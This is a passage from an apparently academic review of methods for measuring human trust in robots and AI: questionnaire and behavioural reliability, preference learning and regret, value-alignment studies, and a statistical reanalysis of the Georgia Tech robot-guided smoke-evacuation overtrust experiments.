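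Many tests of behaviour are probably less reliable than questionnaires, because each person makes only one choice. Someone may follow a robot's wrong directions because she is distracted, or ignore them because she knows the building. If two such choices by the same people have a correlation of only 0.2, a single choice has a reliability of 0.2. Averaging several choices makes the test more reliable, just as adding items does for a questionnaire.

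| Choices per person | Reliability of the behavioural test | Observed correlation (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

An experimenter can't just present 16 wrong directions, since most people would stop trusting the robot after the first few. The table also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people both rate the robot highly and obey it because they want to please the experimenter, the observed correlation will be too high instead of too low.

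Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but with small samples the estimate is nearly useless. With 30 participants, an observed correlation of 0.38 is compatible with anything from about 0.02 to 0.65. Dividing those limits by √(0.8 × 0.5) gives a range from 0.04 to just over 1, though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Trust scores predict what people say they will do. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, statistical models that included the scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.84 or higher. But people answered the trust and intention questions in one sitting, after reading about a system they never used. The questions also overlap, since agreeing that a system is dependable is close to agreeing that "I would follow the system's recommendation."

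Research on acceptance often relies on self-report too. Cirasa and Conti, in *Mapping trust and cultural dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, found only seven suitable studies of trust and culture among 104 articles, and none of the seven involved a physical robot. Several linked trust to the intention to use robots, which is stated acceptance. *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* measured older adults' acceptance with eight questionnaire items and their trust with 15, but also counted how often they picked each robot during a game they played with the robots. These choices are behaviour, but they don't show whether anyone would keep using the robot at home.

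People's actual reliance on a partner can differ considerably from their trust ratings. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), 100 people recruited online worked with a partner introduced as an AI, a robot or a human. Participants gave the human higher trust ratings during the task than the robot (3.66 compared with 3.30) but relied on the human less often (22% of the time compared with 28%). In the same experiment, the robot scored higher than the human on the MDMT (3.87 compared with 3.31).

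These results don't establish that the MDMT predicts reliance while the simpler rating doesn't. With 33 or 34 people per group, and judging by the averages and standard deviations, none of the three differences would be significant in an ordinary two-group test. Group averages also can't show whether individuals who trusted their partner more also relied on it more.

A weak correlation between trust scores and behaviour is not enough to discredit a questionnaire. It could come from a noisy test of behaviour, from a scale that measures something other than trust, or from the many other things that affect reliance, such as workload and self-confidence. If everybody in a study obeys the robot, behaviour does not vary, so even a good scale cannot correlate with it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure the reliability of the behavioural test, which requires more than one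 choice per person.

### What to ask people and what to observe

Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026), in *The human-robot interaction scale database*, argue that researchers can't capture perceptions and emotions by observing behaviour, because these are not directly visible. Researchers would have to ask the night nurse, for example, to learn that she disagrees with her delivery robot and feels pressured to follow it. Similarly, a patient may stand still while a robot lifts his arm because he is comfortable or because he is frightened, and the hospital should want to know which.

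Open questions are often better than scales for finding out why people trust or distrust a robot. A trust score of 3 doesn't show whether a nurse doubts the robot's navigation or its designers' motives, and the hospital would need to respond differently to each. People don't always know why they acted as they did, but they can usually report that they felt rushed or embarrassed.

Questionnaires can't establish whether people would catch a fault. If researchers ask the nurse whether she would notice the robot delivering the wrong medicine, she can only predict her own behavior, probably while imagining herself rested and attentive. A low trust score doesn't guarantee caution either, since people have obeyed a faulty home robot they said they distrusted. The hospital would have to load a harmless but wrong package during an ordinary shift to find out whether she sends it back.

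## Studies of whether a robot acts on people's goals

A questionnaire can record that a woman thinks her kitchen robot understands what she wants. To find out whether she is right, researchers need a separate description of her goals. A limit on salt is easy to check because she can state it as a number. Most goals are harder to check because people want several things at once and seldom know how much of one they would give up for another. Researchers therefore often show people pairs of behaviours and infer their goals from their choices.

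### Learning goals from choices

Take a hypothetical robot arm that hands a man a cup. Researchers describe each possible motion by its features, here its speed and the clearance it leaves around his body. They then assume that the value of a motion to him, called its reward, is a weighted sum of those features:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂

The φs are the feature scores, and the ws are weights for how much he cares about each feature. A fast motion scores 8 for speed and 3 for clearance, while a slow one scores 2 and 6. If his weights are 1 for speed and 3 for clearance, the fast motion is worth 8 + 9 = 17 and the slow one 2 + 18 = 20.

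People sometimes pick the option they value less, through haste or indifference. The usual choice model allows for this by making the better option more probable, not certain:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and at a high β he almost always chooses it. With β = 0.2, this man picks the slow motion 65% of the time.

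The robot uses the same formula in reverse to infer the man's weights from his choice. Suppose it considers only two sets of weights, (1, 3) and (2, 1), and starts by treating them as equally likely. Someone with weights (2, 1) would value the fast motion at 19 and the slow one at 10, and would pick the slow one only 14% of the time. If the man picks the slow motion, the probability that his weights are (1, 3) rises from 50% to 82%, or 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.14). More choices, between motions that differ in other ways, would narrow down his weights further.

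People find it difficult to write the weights down directly. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), when participants saw only the reward functions, 55% did no better than chance at selecting ones that would improve a system's behaviour. Most did better with a score that compared their own ranking of behaviours with the ranking each function implied.

### Regret

Regret is the value of the best available behaviour minus the value of what the robot does, both calculated with the person's own weights. On the first day the arm learns the weights (1, 3) and moves slowly, so its regret is 0. A month later the man is used to the arm and would like his tea sooner. His weights are now (2, 1), which make the fast motion worth 19 and the slow one 10. If the arm still acts on his first-day answers, its regret is 9, although it was judged aligned in the first test.

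When a robot is unsure of the weights, its expected regret is the average regret over all the weights it considers possible. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), which tested a way of teaching preferences with 101 online participants, uses this measure. After the man's first choice, the arm gives an 18% chance to the wrong weights. Acting on them would lose him 3 points, so its expected regret is 0.54.

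Regret has no natural unit, so it is hard to compare between people. Doubling all the man's weights and halving β would double his regret without changing any predicted choice.

Researchers could instead compare the robot's weights with the person's, but this can give a different answer. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposed four measures of how well a person's and a machine's reward functions agree and tested them in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, pointed to two components, feature alignment (how similar the features and weights are) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting behaviour is).

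In the robot arm example, a test with only the fast and slow motions would miss the robot's error about the man's weights. The slow motion is better whenever clearance weighs more than twice as much as speed, so a robot that believes his weights are (1, 10) instead of (1, 3) still chooses correctly between the two. If a third motion with speed 7 and clearance 5 is added, it is the best of the three by his real weights, with a score of 22. The robot still prefers the slow motion, with a regret of 2.

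### Whether better alignment raises trust

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports the clearest test of whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities. Fifty-four University of Michigan students played a computer game in which a soldier searches 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, an automated adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which reduced the soldier's health if a gunman was there. Players could ignore the advice.

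Each student played three missions. In one, the adviser used fixed weights for health and time. In another, it estimated the student's weights from their choices and adopted them. In the remaining mission, it estimated the weights but did not act on them, and the results were close to those for fixed weights. Before each mission, students moved a slider to show how much they cared about health compared with time, and Bhat and Shi used that answer as the weights when they scored the outcome.

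In the first experiment, with 30 students, learning started from an estimate based on earlier players. In the second, with 24 students, it started without any information about what players want.

| Average result | Good estimate, fixed weights | Good estimate, adopted weights | No estimate, fixed weights | No estimate, adopted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
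| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Outcome by the student's own weights | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Adopting the students' weights greatly raised trust in the second experiment but made no difference in the first. Students trusted the adviser with fixed weights far more in the first experiment than in the second, probably because its weights happened to be close to theirs, which left little for learning to improve. Students in the first experiment also said they would be less willing to rely on the adviser that adapted, perhaps because it was less predictable.

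The good estimate came from earlier players in the same population, so it fitted new students well. Bhat and Shi acknowledge that an estimate this accurate would be harder to get for a more varied public. A robot that starts from Michigan students' preferences might seem to need no personalisation when tested on other Michigan students, but then serve a retired nurse badly.

Better alignment did not significantly improve the outcome in either experiment. Bhat and Shi conclude that the adaptive adviser maintained performance while raising trust, but the second experiment was too small to show that performance stayed the same. If a student's scores in different missions correlate at about 0.5, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference as large as the 5.7 points observed. The students also reduced the harm from the fixed adviser by rejecting nearly 12 of its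 40 recommendations. The outcome therefore measures the adviser and the student together, and regret calculated on the recommendations alone would have tested the adviser more directly.

Other work mostly supports the effect on trust. In one study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a robot judged either correctly or incorrectly whether its partner was inclined to take risks. People gave lower trustworthiness ratings to the robot that misjudged them, and their trust in that robot fell over time. The simulations in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) suggest that alignment matters for trust when the task's overall risk is high. This is plausible because a badly aligned recommendation can do little harm in a low-risk task.

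People may not like a partner that helps them get a good result. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment in which 241 people played the cooperative card game Hanabi with software partners. Features of the partner's play, such as how varied its actions were, predicted people's preferences better than the team's final score did.

Bhat and Shi did not ask the students in their experiments whether the adviser shared their priorities, so perceived alignment may or may not explain why trust rose. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) checks for this by testing whether people can tell a "value-aware" robot from another robot before testing whether they follow it more readily.

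### Goals that researchers assign

Alignment is easier to measure if the researchers choose the goals themselves. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gave each player percentages for four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. Three simulated robot scouts, which did not know the percentages, proposed moves and inferred the goals from which proposals the player accepted. Some players saw only the proposals, some also saw a one-sentence reason for each, and some saw a fuller explanation of each proposal's benefits and drawbacks.

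Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the four goals with the true ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. At the end of the game, τ averaged about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. If no goals are tied, a τ of 0.2 means the scouts put 60% of the pairs in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%. The groups gave feedback for about the same number of rounds, so the explanations seem to have made the feedback more useful.

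Players also estimated which goals the scouts had inferred, and those given full explanations were the most accurate. These estimates can be checked against a correct answer, unlike ratings of whether the scouts feel aligned. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, however. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players may have trusted the scouts with or without full explanations because the scouts always reached their destination. With 45 players per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in trust.

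The analysis covers 135 psychology students, after the researchers removed 13 others as statistical outliers. More importantly, the students were given goals instead of using their own. A student told that time is worth 60% can check a proposal against that figure on the screen, but the man with the robot arm has no such figure, and his preference may change while he is answering. The experiment is good evidence that robots can infer a fixed goal from a few rounds of yes-or-no feedback, but it doesn't show that they would serve the students' own goals.

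### When people feel well represented

Until recently, researchers mostly wrote their own questions to measure perceived alignment. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire with two parts. Value understanding covers statements such as "[This system/agent] can put itself in my shoes", and value manifestation covers whether the outcome was what the person wanted. The woman with the kitchen robot might rate it high on understanding but, if she read its log, low on manifestation.

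Among 225 online participants from the United States and Britain, the two parts of the alignment measure correlated with a trust questionnaire at 0.60 and 0.64, so perceived alignment and trust overlap considerably but are not the same. Participants rated a self-driving car that turned carefully across traffic as better aligned than one that took a risk, with an effect size (d) of about 0.8 on value manifestation.

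But these people had only watched a video of the car. Others read a chat in which a travel assistant either planned a budget trip to London or confused the city with London, Ontario. They judged how well the assistant served a request the researchers had written. The questionnaire can detect an obvious mistake of this kind, but the tests didn't compare anyone's rating with how well a system served that person's own goals.

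Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, did make such a comparison, though with software instead of a robot. Twelve people in Britain helped build language-model agents to answer questions about home energy on their behalf. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the description was revised and the agent answered again.

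Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. When Fell gave people and agents new questions, however, some agents agreed with their owners on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. The agents never chose a neutral answer, though people sometimes did. One question was about slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power is available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents stressed the benefit to the grid.

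The participants had not seen these later disagreements. They had judged their agents mainly on the interview, where repeated corrections usually led to a good match. Fell argues that taking part can itself produce overtrust, partly because people who helped make something want it to succeed, and partly because people tend to accept general statements as personal ones if someone presents them that way.

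Fell also warns against treating the second set of answers as the truth. Most people have no settled opinion on electricity tariffs, and their answers can change from one week to the next. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One had opposed automatic control of appliances, but realised after reading the agent's answer that he objected only to control by other companies. The agent may have helped him work out what he already thought, or it may have persuaded him to change his mind. Either way, his regret would fall without any change in the agent, because his weights had moved towards it.

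With 12 people, the study can't show how common this gap is, but it suggests that larger studies should also compare each person's answers with those of somebody else's agent. If 10 out of 12 people support a proposal and every agent supports it, 10 agents match their owners even if none has learned anything about its owner. If somebody else's agent matches a person as well as their own does, personalisation hasn't improved the match, even if the person feels well represented.

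The same problem could affect household robots that use language models. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of everyday household activities for robots that have to respect both people's preferences and physical limits. A robot that scores high on such a benchmark can satisfy the preferences in the benchmark's tasks, but whether a particular family would agree with the robot depends on how closely the family's preferences match those.

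### The Moral Machine

Studies of personal goals are often very small. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested its method on 21 people at the University of Waterloo, who judged whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully, and on another nine, who decided whom a self-driving car should hit. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online game with a very large sample.

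In the game, visitors see a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone and choose between two outcomes, whose victims may differ in age, sex or social status. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people made them, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. Even if each person had made only one choice, the random error in a worldwide percentage would be about 0.03 percentage points.

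Awad and his colleagues found that the countries fell into three large clusters and that the differences between them correlated with institutions and cultural traits. For example, the preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a cluster that included many Asian and Middle Eastern countries than in the other two.

The visitors had chosen to play, however, and people without internet access or any interest in such a game are missing. The team itself describes the sample as self-selected. This can change which behaviour looks aligned, as the robot arm shows. Suppose 80% of a sample have the weights (1, 3) and the rest have (2, 1). The slow motion then has an average regret of 1.8 and the fast one 2.4, so the slow motion seems the better choice for everyone. If the population is in fact evenly split, the slow motion has an average regret of 4.5 and the fast one only 1.5.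 Millions more volunteers of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. (The averages also assume that a point of regret means the same to everybody.)

Another criticism is that the dilemmas are unrealistic, because real drivers hardly ever have to choose whom to kill. Awad's team replied in an interview with Inside Science that over millions or billions of traffic situations, either more cyclists or more passengers will die. A car's designers would then be making a similar trade-off without ever facing a single stark choice. This is a good reason to study how people weigh the risks to different road users, but a weaker defence of asking about a victim's wealth, which a car is unlikely to know.

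Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people seemed to want cars to value lives unequally only because the game made them choose between two victims. When Bigman and Gray revised the format, people wanted cars to treat lives equally.

The choice model partly addresses this objection, though the statistical argument does not. If age didn't matter to people, its weight would be zero and they would spare the younger person only half the time, so a consistent preference for the young shows that age affects their choices. But the model can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one that people apply every time. Someone who thinks age should not count, but always uses it to break a tie when forced to choose, produces the same data as someone who cares about age a great deal. Forty million forced choices can therefore show whom people prefer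 to spare, but not whether they would want a car to act on that preference.

### Which claims a study supports

"Users found the robot aligned" can describe quite different findings, depending on whose goals the researchers used and how they checked them.

| What the researchers have | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| Ratings from people who watched a robot serve somebody else | Viewers like these thought it served that person well |
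| Ratings from users, without a record of their goals | These users felt well served |
| A robot that inferred goals the researchers had assigned | It can learn goals of this kind from this kind of feedback |
| Users' own goals, recorded separately, and the robot's regret | It served these users' stated goals in the tasks tested, at that time |
| Choices from millions of volunteers | These volunteers lean a certain way when they must choose |

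The company that makes the robot arm might test it on 50 engineering students, record their weights beforehand and find almost no regret. It could then say that the arm served those students' stated goals in handing over a cup, but not promise a care home that its residents would find the arm aligned, because they may care much more about clearance. The company would do better to supply the choice test with the arm, so that each resident can set their own weights, and to repeat the test after a month.

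## Experiments in which a robot gives wrong guidance

A robot arm that knows its owner's priorities will still sometimes make mistakes, and the choice test can't show whether he would notice one and stop the arm. To study how people respond to errors, researchers make a robot fail on purpose and record whether people still follow its guidance. In the best-known experiment of this kind, every participant followed a robot during what looked like a fire, including those who had just watched it get lost. Researchers still cite the experiment as a warning ten years later. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a paper on how robots should behave in evacuations, refers to the risk that people "might blindly follow a malfunctioning robot into danger".

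### The smoke experiment

Paul Robinette and four colleagues ran the experiment at Georgia Tech and published it as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each volunteer was to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also said they were testing how well the robot guided people to a room. They did not mention an emergency.

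Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot guided volunteers to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led some volunteers straight to the room. With others, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had used to enter the building was elsewhere and had exit signs.

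All 26 people in the main experiment went where the robot pointed. Thirteen of them had seen it take a roundabout route, and Robinette had expected that group to ignore the robot.

All 26 people followed the robot, but the exact 95% interval for the true rate extends down to 87%. At that rate, the chance that all 26 would follow is 2.5% (0.025^(1/26) ≈ 0.87). For the 13 people who had seen the robot fail, the lower limit is 75% (0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.75). The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that most such people abandon a robot after one failure, but up to a quarter of them might. If the failure had lowered the true rate from 100% to 85%, all 13 would still have followed about one time in eight.

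These intervals cover only random error. Most of the volunteers were college students, and people at an engineering university may have unusual expectations of robots.

The count also leaves some people out. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology blog, reports that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that another two stayed in the room. If those last two count as not following the robot, the result becomes 26 out of 28, with an interval of about 76% to 99%. They may never have seen the robot's directions, in which case they didn't reject them. But a building manager who wants to know how many people such a robot would get out has to include them.

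### Robots that failed during the emergency

Robinette's team then ran three small follow-up tests, listed in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by team member Alan Wagner. In one, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said so. In another, with five participants, the robot was immobilised. In the last, with six participants, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

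Government Technology reports that between 33% and 80% of people kept following the robot when it erred during the emergency itself. These groups had six and five people, so the percentages must represent two out of six and four out of five. According to Robinette's tally in R&D World, 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Everyone in the remaining group must therefore have followed it.

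| What the robot did | People | Followed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the conference room | 13 | 13 | 75–100% |
| Took a roundabout route | 13 | 13 | 75–100% |
| Broke down on the way | 5 | 5 | 48–100% |
| Was immobilised | 5 | 4 | 28–99% |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 4–78% |

The last row matters most for the claim that people follow robots blindly, because it is the only test in which the robot clearly pointed somewhere useless. In the main experiment, the robot had made mistakes earlier but pointed to an exit during the emergency. The way back also led through a smoke-filled hallway, so turning towards the back of the building may have looked sensible. It is therefore unclear whether the 26 people who followed the robot to an exit were over-relying on it.

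The paper's summary correctly reports that most people shown the dark room "did not choose to safely exit the way they entered". Only two of the six did, but two of the other four stood beside the robot instead of going where it pointed. Apart from one person in the immobilised group, everyone who declined to follow the robot was in this group of six. If the robot's behaviour had no effect on who followed it, and four of the 32 people in the main experiment and the dark-room test were going to decline anyway, the chance of all four being in the group of six would be about 1 in 2,400. People evidently responded to an error that they could see while the alarm was sounding.

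### Simulated evacuations

The unanimous result surprised the researchers partly because their own simulations had produced the opposite. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people recruited online moved through a virtual office. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then told them that a fire alarm had gone off and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds to leave. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while signs pointed to another exit about equally far away.

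Of the 56 people whom the robot had led directly, 71% followed it in the emergency, compared with 24% of the 58 who had taken the detour. The difference of 47 percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points, so chance can't explain it.

The robot could undo the effect of the detour by displaying "This exit is closer" during the emergency. Significantly more people then followed it, although the exit was no closer than the marked one. An apology or a promise to do better also worked during the emergency, but neither made a significant difference when the robot gave it straight after the detour. The researchers excluded people who couldn't recall the robot's message, so the groups that saw a message contained only attentive people. The control groups saw no message and couldn't be screened this way, which makes comparing them with the message groups less reliable than comparing the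 two routes.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a second set of simulations, in which people decided before each of two mazes whether to use a robot guide. In one version they could earn a bonus for getting out fast, and in the other they had to imagine an emergency, which they "survived" if they found the exit within 60 seconds. The researchers compared people who had used a good guide in the first maze with those who had used a bad one, which either wandered or stopped in the wrong place.

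In the emergency version, 29 of the 30 people with a good guide used it again, compared with about half of the 60 with a bad one. In the bonus version, 42 of the 60 people with a bad guide used it again, but only 24 of the 60 said they trusted it. Curiosity helps to explain this gap. In their comments, 15 of the 42 gave it as a reason, as did 13 of those who went back to the bad guide in the emergency version. Following a robot can therefore reflect curiosity about what it will do next rather than trust.

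The maze study also shows how hard it is to stage a failure that people recognise. In pilot tests, a robot searched the whole maze except the part with the exit, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When another robot kept driving into a wall, people did not understand that it had failed. A researcher who records only that people stayed with such a robot might mistake their failure to notice a problem for overtrust.

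### Why live and simulated results differ

*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger makes people more willing to follow a faulty robot, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. Two findings count against this. Wagner's slides record low scores for realism in the live experiment, so the participants may not have felt much danger. In the mazes, fewer people chose the robot the first time in an imagined emergency (70%) than when only a bonus was at stake (85%), and many of those who refused wrote that they didn't want to put their life in the hands of a machine. This comparison is rough because the robots in the two versions looked different.

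A simpler explanation is that the instructions differed. In the virtual office, a message told people that they could choose any path and that their choice wouldn't affect their payment. The live participants weren't told this. They had come to follow a robot, and when the alarm sounded they had to decide for themselves whether that task was over.

People in the simulation also seem to have been more aware of the nearby marked exit. Of the 149 people in all groups who didn't follow the robot, 126 went to that exit. In the live experiment, according to Wagner, few people noticed the exit sign and most focused on the robot. Someone who has overlooked the sign has less reason to doubt the robot, however badly it performed earlier.

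A later simulation gives this idea some support. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner) tested 480 people in another virtual office, where neither exit was visible at first. In half the groups, a crowd of virtual people ran the other way. The table shows how many people followed a robot that led them in person.

| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
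| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |

The earlier mistake reduced following by 15 points without a crowd, which could be chance with 60 people per group, and by 33 points with a crowd. The difference between those reductions could also be chance, but it makes sense that a robot's record matters more when people have somebody else to follow. The live participants had no crowd, so their situation was closer to the top row. Even so, if the true rate of following after a mistake were 60%, all 13 would follow only about once in 800 tries, so something else must have kept them following the robot.

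Members of the same research group later repeated the live part of the design. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports that a smoke alarm surprised 112 people during a study with a robot, which then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. 95.28% followed it, so the high rate in the first experiment was not a chance result. But the later study compared people alone with people in groups, and two ways of designing the robots, so it doesn't settle whether a robot's earlier failure affects how many people follow it.

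### Obedience, disbelief and politeness

Robinette and his colleagues called the behaviour overtrust, and *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* later stated as an established result that evacuees tend to overtrust such robots. But the researchers had also listed other explanations, The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2016. The participants might have known they were in no real danger, been polite to the robot, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Young students might also trust technology more than other people do.

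The last of these is about who took part, and a more varied sample would test it. The others are harder to address, because they mean that following the robot may be weak evidence of trust.

Obedience to the experimenter is a plausible explanation. Orne's participants added up random digits for hours because a psychologist asked them to, and people that compliant would probably also walk to the back of a building. The two people who stood beside the robot instead of entering the dark room seem more likely to have been waiting for instructions than to have trusted it. However, all five people in one group followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down. They may have assumed that somebody had repaired it.

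Researchers could test this explanation by ending the study before the alarm. They would pay the participant, say that the session was over, and sound the alarm as the participant collected their coat. Anyone who followed the robot then would not be doing so to finish the task. If 95% followed during the session and 70% followed after it, a team would need about 36 people in each group to detect the difference with 80% power, which is more than the whole main experiment had.

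The low realism scores are the best evidence that people thought the danger was staged. A participant who suspects a drill loses nothing by following the robot, and may even find it fun. But everyone in the simulations knew there was no fire, and most still abandoned the robot after its detour in the virtual office, so disbelief alone doesn't make people follow. It might when combined with obedience, if people who recognise a test conclude that the robot is part of it.

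Interviews can help here if they begin with an open question, such as "What did you think was happening when the alarm went off?", before the interviewer reveals the purpose of the study. The answers still need caution, because people who followed a robot the wrong way may prefer to say they saw through the trick. Behavior under real stakes would be stronger evidence. Researchers cannot start a real fire, but they could let participants lose something they value, such as most of a generous payment. The $1 bonus in the maze study was too small, since about half of the participants ranked time or fun above money.

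Politeness matters more when a robot makes a personal request. Robinette and colleagues cite an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015) in which people carried out a robot's unusual request even after it had made errors. In their own maze study, by contrast, errors discouraged many people from relying on the robot. They think the threat to survival in the maze made people concentrate on getting out. They also acknowledge that Salem's participants met a real robot, while their own only saw one on a screen.

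In Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, 75% of people followed a robot that led them when it had made no mistake and there was no crowd. When three stationary robots pointed the way instead, only 27% followed. Politeness might explain the difference, since walking away from a guide that stops and comes back for you may feel rude. But a moving guide is also easier to follow than a series of pointing arms, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

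Letting participants decline the robot's guidance in private would test whether they follow it out of politeness. For example, they could choose their exit on a wall map inside the conference room, before they met the robot again and with no experimenter watching. If they chose the robot's exit as often in private as in front of the robot, politeness would be an unlikely cause.

### People who don't know they are in a study

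The most direct way to remove the experimenter's influence is to test people who haven't agreed to take part in a study. In an experiment by Booth and colleagues (2017), which Wagner summarises, a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

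These students weren't trying to complete a task for a researcher, and they had no reason to think the situation was staged. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the smoke test that people comply with robots in ordinary life. It is weaker evidence that they trust robots too much, because a student may think of a bomb, consider it extremely unlikely, and reasonably open the door. Some of the 15 may also have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about risks. The sample is also small, so the confidence interval for 13 out of 15 is wide, at about 60% to 98%.

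The summary doesn't say how often students let in a human visitor with the same excuse. If they open the door to 80% of people carrying a parcel, the experiment shows only that they are careless about doors. But if the figure is 40%, the robot is getting past a check that stops most people, and the residence would have good reason to worry about robots in particular.

### Was it reasonable to follow the robot?

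Following the robot may also have been sensible. It carried the words "Emergency Guide Robot", lit up when the alarm sounded and pointed in a clear direction. A visitor who didn't know the building could reasonably have inferred that somebody had programmed the robot with the locations of the exits.

A visitor who sees an emergency robot get lost once may still have good reason to follow it. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot knows the exits, and that a robot that doesn't know them is three times as likely to get lost on the way to a conference room. After watching it get lost, she should lower the odds that it knows the exits from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%. If she thinks the smoky route back has only a 60% chance of being safe, she should still follow the robot.

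In their paper, the researchers call it concerning that participants still believed in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it make mistakes in a related task. Wagner said at the time that people seem to think robots know more about the world than they really do. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) likewise suggests that people might assume a robot has knowledge.

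The disagreement is partly about how closely the two tasks are related. A robot that can't find a conference room may have a faulty map, in which case it will probably get the exits wrong as well. Or it may have a good map of the exits and a poor one of the offices. The experiment gave participants no way to tell which. The dark-room test did, because the error concerned the exit itself, and four of the six people declined to go to the dark room. The sentence "This exit is closer" also fits this explanation, since it gave people in the simulation a false reason to follow the robot.

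A visitor who reasons well from a misleading label may still trust a robot far too much. In that case the label is at fault, and the remedy is to change what the robot tells people about itself. The researchers similarly wrote that a robot in a dangerous situation must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when it is malfunctioning.

To test whether people reason from the label, researchers could show a second group the same robot with "Mail delivery" on its side. If far fewer people followed it, the robot's stated purpose would matter, whereas a similar number would mean that people follow whatever is lit up and pointing. A third group could see an illuminated arrow, and a fourth a person in a high-visibility vest. The arrow and the person should make the same earlier mistake as the robot, because otherwise a difference between groups could come from the guide's record and not its type.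 If people followed the arrow as readily as the robot after that mistake, the result would be about guidance in emergencies, not about robots.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says that the group's earlier work left many factors unexplored and that running such experiments in person is daunting, which is partly why the group is developing virtual-reality evacuations. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for live tests in which the robot changes its directions halfway through the evacuation, or in which actors ignore the robot while the participant watches. The actors would show participants that they are free to disobey. If most participants still followed the robot to the far exit, it would be much harder to argue that they were only doing what they thought the experiment required.

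## Measuring over-reliance from behaviour

In the evacuation experiments, the robot usually pointed to a real exit, so it was hard to tell who had relied on it too much. Someone who follows correct advice blindly makes the same choice as someone who has checked it, so a study of over-reliance has to include advice that the researchers know is wrong. It should also record what each person would have done alone.

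### Two error rates

With known errors, researchers can calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / wrong advice given

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / right advice given

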